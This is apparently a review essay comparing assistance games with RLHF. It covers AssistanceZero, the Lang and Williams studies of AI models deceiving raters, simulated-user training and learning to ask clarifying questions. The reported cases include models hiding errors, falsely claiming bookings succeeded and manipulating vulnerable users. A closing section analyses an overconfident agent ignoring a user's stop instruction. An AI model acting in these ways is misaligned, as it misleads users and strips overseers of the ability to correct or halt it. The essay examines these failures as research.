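The SFT assistant corresponds to an early stage of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a full RLHF assistant, partly because RLHF usually assumes a single agent and MBAG has two. Another reason is that RLHF for language models has people compare conversations that differ only in the last message, which in MBAG would mean comparing single actions. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The researchers add that SFT alone often brings language models close to the performance of RLHF.

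The original method might solve the difficulty with single actions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of behavior, and raters could similarly compare two longer stretches of an assistant's building. The point about SFT is also weak here, because an assistant that builds 3% of the house leaves a later training stage a lot of room to improve. The experiments show that AssistanceZero beats imitation and PPO, but they don't settle how it compares with RLHF.

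The assistant also couldn't ask questions. It and the person could see each other's actions but had no other way to communicate. The assistant could learn by watching, or by placing a block and seeing whether the person broke it, though breaking it used up one of the person's actions. It couldn't follow a plan that depends on asking, like the one in Shah's pie example.

The researchers also did not measure how much AssistanceZero gains from planning to learn. They could have tested this by keeping the goal prediction fixed during each search and updating it only after real actions. That would have turned the assistant into something close to a reward learner that keeps learning while it works. If this version had done just as well, AssistanceZero's results would be due to predicting houses well, not to planning to learn, the feature that separates assistance from reward learning.

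### Solving for both players

AssistanceZero looks for a best response to one model of the human. Two papers from 2026 instead use much smaller games and look for policies for both players that work well together.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that AssistanceZero performs well in experiments but isn't proven to play optimally. In their own approach, the human's algorithm computes a good joint plan from the preferences seen so far and plays the human's part in it. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, which uses the rewards to find the best response. The human's algorithm rarely changes the plan, so the assistant has time to learn these responses.

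The benchmark is 63% of the best fixed pair's reward. The average shortfall from it per round shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing a new plan, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. To achieve these rates in practice, real people would have to follow the algorithm, and the assistant would have to see the reward after every round, which the MBAG assistant never does. The paper leaves open how to handle long interactions with one fixed preference, such as building a house.

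Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the blocks example, in which a robot that expects people to ignore it can't tell whether a block at the side means shape A or shape B. Their method adds one round in which the person and the robot reason about each other. A person who wants B and anticipates the robot's confusion will choose the top, which is just as good for building B. The robot expects this, so it can be certain that a block at the side means A, whatever it believed before. Neither signal makes the person's own move any worse, and the paper proves that the resulting pair of policies is optimal in games with this property.

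The gain depends on people signaling in this way. In the paper's scoring, each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1, so the two players can earn at most 2 on the next turn. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the person wants A. With a person who signals, the new robot earns 2 and the old one averages 1.5. With a person who ignores the robot and chooses at random between equally good moves, the old robot still averages 1.5, but the new one averages 1.25 because it mistakes some people who want B for people who want A.

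The method also requires every goal to have at least one action that signals only that goal. MBAG has far more possible houses than actions, so a single action can't identify the house. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case in which actions narrow down the possible goals over several steps.

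## Could assistance games replace RLHF for language models?

In Minecraft, a program can compare every block with the house plan, but a chatbot's users rarely write down everything they want, so RLHF relies on people to judge the answers. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF therefore rewards models for fooling the people who judge them and discourages the models from asking questions. They outline a way to train language models in an assistance game instead. Researchers have since tried most parts of that outline on small models, with mixed results.

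### The case against RLHF

Raters can only reward an answer for how good it looks to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when raters see only part of what a model does. Let G be the true total reward of the model's behavior over some period. A rater who sees part of that behavior forms a belief about the rest and judges the whole by its expected reward under that belief, G_obs. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it trains the model to maximize G_obs as if it were G.

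In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. Suppose also that a rater who sees no errors thinks there is a 70% chance the installation worked. If the installation fails, hiding the error raises G_obs from 0 to 0.7, while G stays at 0.

Assuming that the same events always look the same to raters, Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it has at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the model increases the average amount by which raters overestimate it. The other is overjustification, in which the model gives up real reward to look good, for example by cluttering its output with long logs.

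Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced such behavior in experiments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, some users gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and encourage those habits, while behaving well with everyone else.

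Because the users were simulated, these experiments show what flawed feedback can teach a model, but not how often RLHF teaches it in practice. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

The complaint about clarifying questions is about the length of training episodes. A clarifying question helps with the next answer, but RLHF usually scores only one answer at a time. A rater can still reward a good question, but has to guess how much it will help.

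Training over more turns would correct this but could make manipulation worse if the reward still came from the user. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows how a longer horizon can reward a model for influencing what users do between ratings.

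### The proposed recipe

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch their alternative in a few sentences. It turns a conversation into an assistance game as follows:

- The actions are messages. The human and the assistant take turns until the human ends the conversation, and the state is everything written so far.
- The reward parameters θ are a description of a task, taken from a large collection of things people might want done. The assistant can't see it.
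- The human model is a language model that plays a person with that task. Developers could also fine-tune it on real chats.
- The reward comes from another language model, which reads the task description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task by the end of the conversation. For a coding assistant, hidden tests could do this job.

Since the reward depends on the final result, asking a question that improves the result increases the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this approach to work best for tasks too complex to describe in one or two messages.

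### Does the recipe remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues claim in their introduction that assistance games "remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward. That is true by definition in the mathematical game, but an ideal version of RLHF doesn't reward deception either. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that if raters see everything and choose between examples as the standard model assumes, enough comparisons determine the best policy. It is fairer to compare the two methods as people would carry them out, and for assistance games in practice, Laidlaw and colleagues claim only "less incentive for deception." An assistant that fools the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge.

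The judge has the advantage of being given the task, but it also needs a record of what happened. Suppose the task is to book a flight, the booking fails, and the assistant writes that the flight is booked. A judge that reads only the task description and the conversation will probably mark the task as complete. It needs the booking tool's records to detect the lie. Lang and colleagues' argument covers any evaluator that sees only part of the behavior, so it also applies to a language model that replaces the rater.

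A judge with full records can still make mistakes. Suppose a completed task scores 1 and an incomplete one 0, the booking is impossible, and the judge misses a false claim with probability q. Lying then scores q on average and admitting failure scores 0, so lying is the better strategy for any q above 0. If admitting failure scored 0.2, lying would be better only if the judge missed more than one lie in five. The recipe rewards only task completion, so it gives the assistant no credit for admitting failure.

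Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The judges screened for bad behavior instead of checking against a known goal, so the result is only indirect evidence about the recipe.

Hidden tests are harder to pass with persuasive wording alone, because a computer runs the code. They also give the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the user would never notice. But they cover only what the test writer thought of, so a program can pass them without doing everything the user needs.

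Developers could add the same safeguards to RLHF by giving raters the full task description, the tool records and the test results. Much of the protection against deception therefore comes from better-informed evaluators, which don't require an assistance game.

### Training with simulated users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the whole recipe. A language model summarized what the user wanted in each of about 300,000 real chats. A user simulator, also a language model, received the summary, but the assistant did not. After up to five exchanges, two judge models that were also given the summary scored the conversation from 0 to 10. The judges rated the quality of the responses, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' judge would check whether the task was complete.

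The researchers trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. In one version, the simulator was an ordinary chatbot with instructions to role-play a user. In another, they fine-tuned it on the messages of real users. They then asked 283 people to do writing tasks over at least five turns, choosing at each turn between the replies of two assistants:

| Comparison | Win rate with real users | 95% interval |
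|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played users vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs. role-played users | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant trained on role-played users improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 when tested with its own simulator, but this improvement disappeared when it was tested with people. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no significant benefit on a benchmark of real requests, while using a larger fine-tuned simulator did. As in Minecraft, training with a human model based on real behavior produced a better assistant.

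Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies to real chats, with the same judges and scoring rules. This resembles RLHF in its short horizon, but the scores came from language models rather than a reward model fitted to human judgments. On the benchmark, where each assistant writes only the last reply of a conversation, the single-turn assistant tied with the best multi-turn one, winning 49.3% of comparisons. It beat every assistant trained with role-played users. In full conversations with five simulators, the best multi-turn assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-turn one.

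The benchmark favors the single-turn assistant because it gives no credit for a useful question early in the conversation, while the simulated conversations favor the multi-turn assistant because they resemble its training. The user study would have been a fairer test, but it didn't include the single-turn assistant. Multi-turn training is also possible within RLHF. Suh and colleagues describe a method by Shani and colleagues (2024) that collects preferences between whole conversations.

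Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, dropped the separate judge. Their user simulator writes down its private reaction to each answer, including a rating from 1 to 5, and the assistant trains on these ratings. These assistants were competitive with those trained by external judges, and training took less than half the computing power. One argument for this design is that an outside judge may not share the user's view of an answer. But the ratings reflect only problems that a user could notice. An assistant could therefore earn a high rating by deceiving the simulated user, which Laidlaw and colleagues wanted their judge to prevent.

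### Learning to ask

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about clarifying questions in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for a picture. An 8-billion-parameter assistant asked questions of a simulated user that had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description recovered. A judge model checked the details one at a time with yes-or-no questions, so the reward was closer to hidden tests than to an overall judgment of the conversation.

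When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask no questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

The trained assistant also did better with people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants looked at a picture, described it in their own words, and answered questions for as long as they liked. The trained assistant's questions increased the similarity between the description and the target by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.018 for the untrained assistant. With the trained assistant, participants also answered fewer questions (2.8 instead of 4.9) and finished sooner (440 seconds instead of 534), although each question was about 21 words longer. The researchers measured similarity automatically,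 so the results don't show whether people were happier with the pictures.

In training, the assistant had to ask a fixed number of questions, so it learned what to ask but not when asking is worthwhile. When Pranav M R and colleagues let it decide in simulation when to stop asking, it stopped too early, and average recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The study therefore doesn't test Laidlaw and colleagues' prediction that an assistant rewarded for the final result will choose to ask questions.

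Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, give a reason to doubt that the reward is enough. They trained agents for customer service and travel booking, and replaced random sentences in the simulated user's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. On the customer service tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time when tested on complete replies and 41.2% when 40% of sentences were missing. An agent trained with 40% of sentences missing did no better in that second test, succeeding 39.2% of the time. On the booking tasks, telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask questions five times as often after a gap, but changed their success rate by less than two points.

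The standard training method gives every turn of a conversation the same credit for the final result, so a useful question gets no more credit than a pointless repeated search. Bao and colleagues instead had the agent write down what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. They then compared turns from different attempts in which the agent had described its situation the same way. With 40% of sentences missing, this raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's success on the booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8%. The gain is modest, given that three runs of one setup elsewhere in the study differed by up to 6.1 points. The main experiments also used only simulated users.

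*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) has the same goal but trains the model to imitate example answers written by an "oracle" assistant that can see the simulated user's beliefs and goals. This avoids having to work out which turn deserves credit for the result. But the oracle has little reason to ask what the user wants because it already knows, so its examples may teach the model to guess instead of asking.

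### How a model is trained and how it behaves

As Shah noted on TalkRL, a model trained with human feedback could behave like an assistance agent. For example, if raters consistently preferred that a chatbot ask about an ambiguous request rather than guess, it could learn to ask. Developers might then get an assistance agent without replacing RLHF.

Shah has himself raised an objection to assistance games that also comes from the gap between training and behavior. If advanced AI comes from scaling up deep learning, training amounts to a search for a program that scores well, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To provide the safety benefits of assistance, that program would have to track its own uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by watching them. But training only constrains the program's behavior on the training inputs. Many programs could behave the same way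 on those inputs, and only some of them would reason like an assistance agent.

Two chatbots might both ask which filling a user wants in a pie, one because it is uncertain and the answer will change what it does, and the other because it has learned that conversations about pies score higher when they contain a question. They may behave identically throughout training but differ on an unfamiliar task. Suh and colleagues' results with role-played users show a milder version of this problem, since good performance in the training conversations did not carry over to people.

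The objection applies less to AssistanceZero because its search explicitly uses a prediction of the goal to plan. But the trained assistant did just as well without the search, and nobody specified how the learned policy chooses actions.

The objection isn't a reason to prefer RLHF, which has the same problem. On TalkRL, Shah described an approach that fits deep learning better, in which people evaluate the behavior a system shows and also look for hypothetical behavior to evaluate. Assistance games could still help by defining what good behavior looks like. Shah said he still agreed that AI systems should reason as the assistance model suggests, but saw less value in further work on the mathematics.

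### Misreading people

An assistance agent learns about θ through a model of how people act on their preferences. If the model is wrong, more evidence can make the agent more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose an assistant is estimating whether a user likes its writing style, and starts at even odds. In its model, satisfied users say thank you 80% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%. After five thank-yous in a row, its odds that the user is satisfied are 4⁵ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. If dissatisfied users actually say thank you 60% of the time, out of politeness, the correct odds are only about 4 to 1.

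More data on people's behavior isn't enough to identify the right model. Lang and colleagues cite a result by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) that people's values and how they act on them can't both be learned from behavior without further assumptions. For example, someone who always accepts the first draft may like it or may dislike arguing.

RLHF also depends on a model of human behavior, because it assumes a particular link between how good an answer is and how often raters choose it. The language-model recipe avoids part of the difficulty by starting from a known task and simulating the user's behavior from it, though the simulator then relies on an assumption about how people behave. Suh and colleagues made their simulator more realistic with data from real chats, but a language model had inferred the users' goals from those same chats. If users wanted something they never expressed,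 the inferred goals are unlikely to include it.

Some people also don't know what they want until they see it. In the standard assistance game, the human knows θ fully, and Pranav M R and colleagues' participants could see the target picture throughout. The researchers acknowledge that preferences in ordinary use may be uncertain or change during the interaction.

### When the assistant stops deferring

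An assistance agent has a reason to accept correction because it is uncertain about θ. The objection is that this reason weakens as the agent learns. Suppose the agent is about to do something worth 1 if the user wants it and −1 if not, and the user tells it to stop. In the agent's human model, users say stop to 95% of the actions they don't want and, by mistake, to 5% of those they do. If the agent was 80% sure that the user wanted the action, the instruction lowers this to 17%, and it stops. If it was 99% sure, it is still 84% sure, and it goes ahead.

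One reply is that the agent is right to carry on, because the user has probably made a mistake and will be better off if it does. This is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. But an agent that has misread its user, like the assistant that mistook politeness for satisfaction, can be just as confident, and the user most needs to be able to stop it then.

The problem is smaller for a chatbot that gets a new task in every conversation, because it starts out uncertain each time. It is more serious for an assistant that works with one person for years and remembers what it learns. Designers could include the user's wish to stay in control in θ, but the agent would then have to estimate how strong that wish is. They could also add a fixed rule that the agent must stop when told to. The rule would work even when the agent is overconfident, but the agent's deference would no longer come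 from its uncertainty about what people want.
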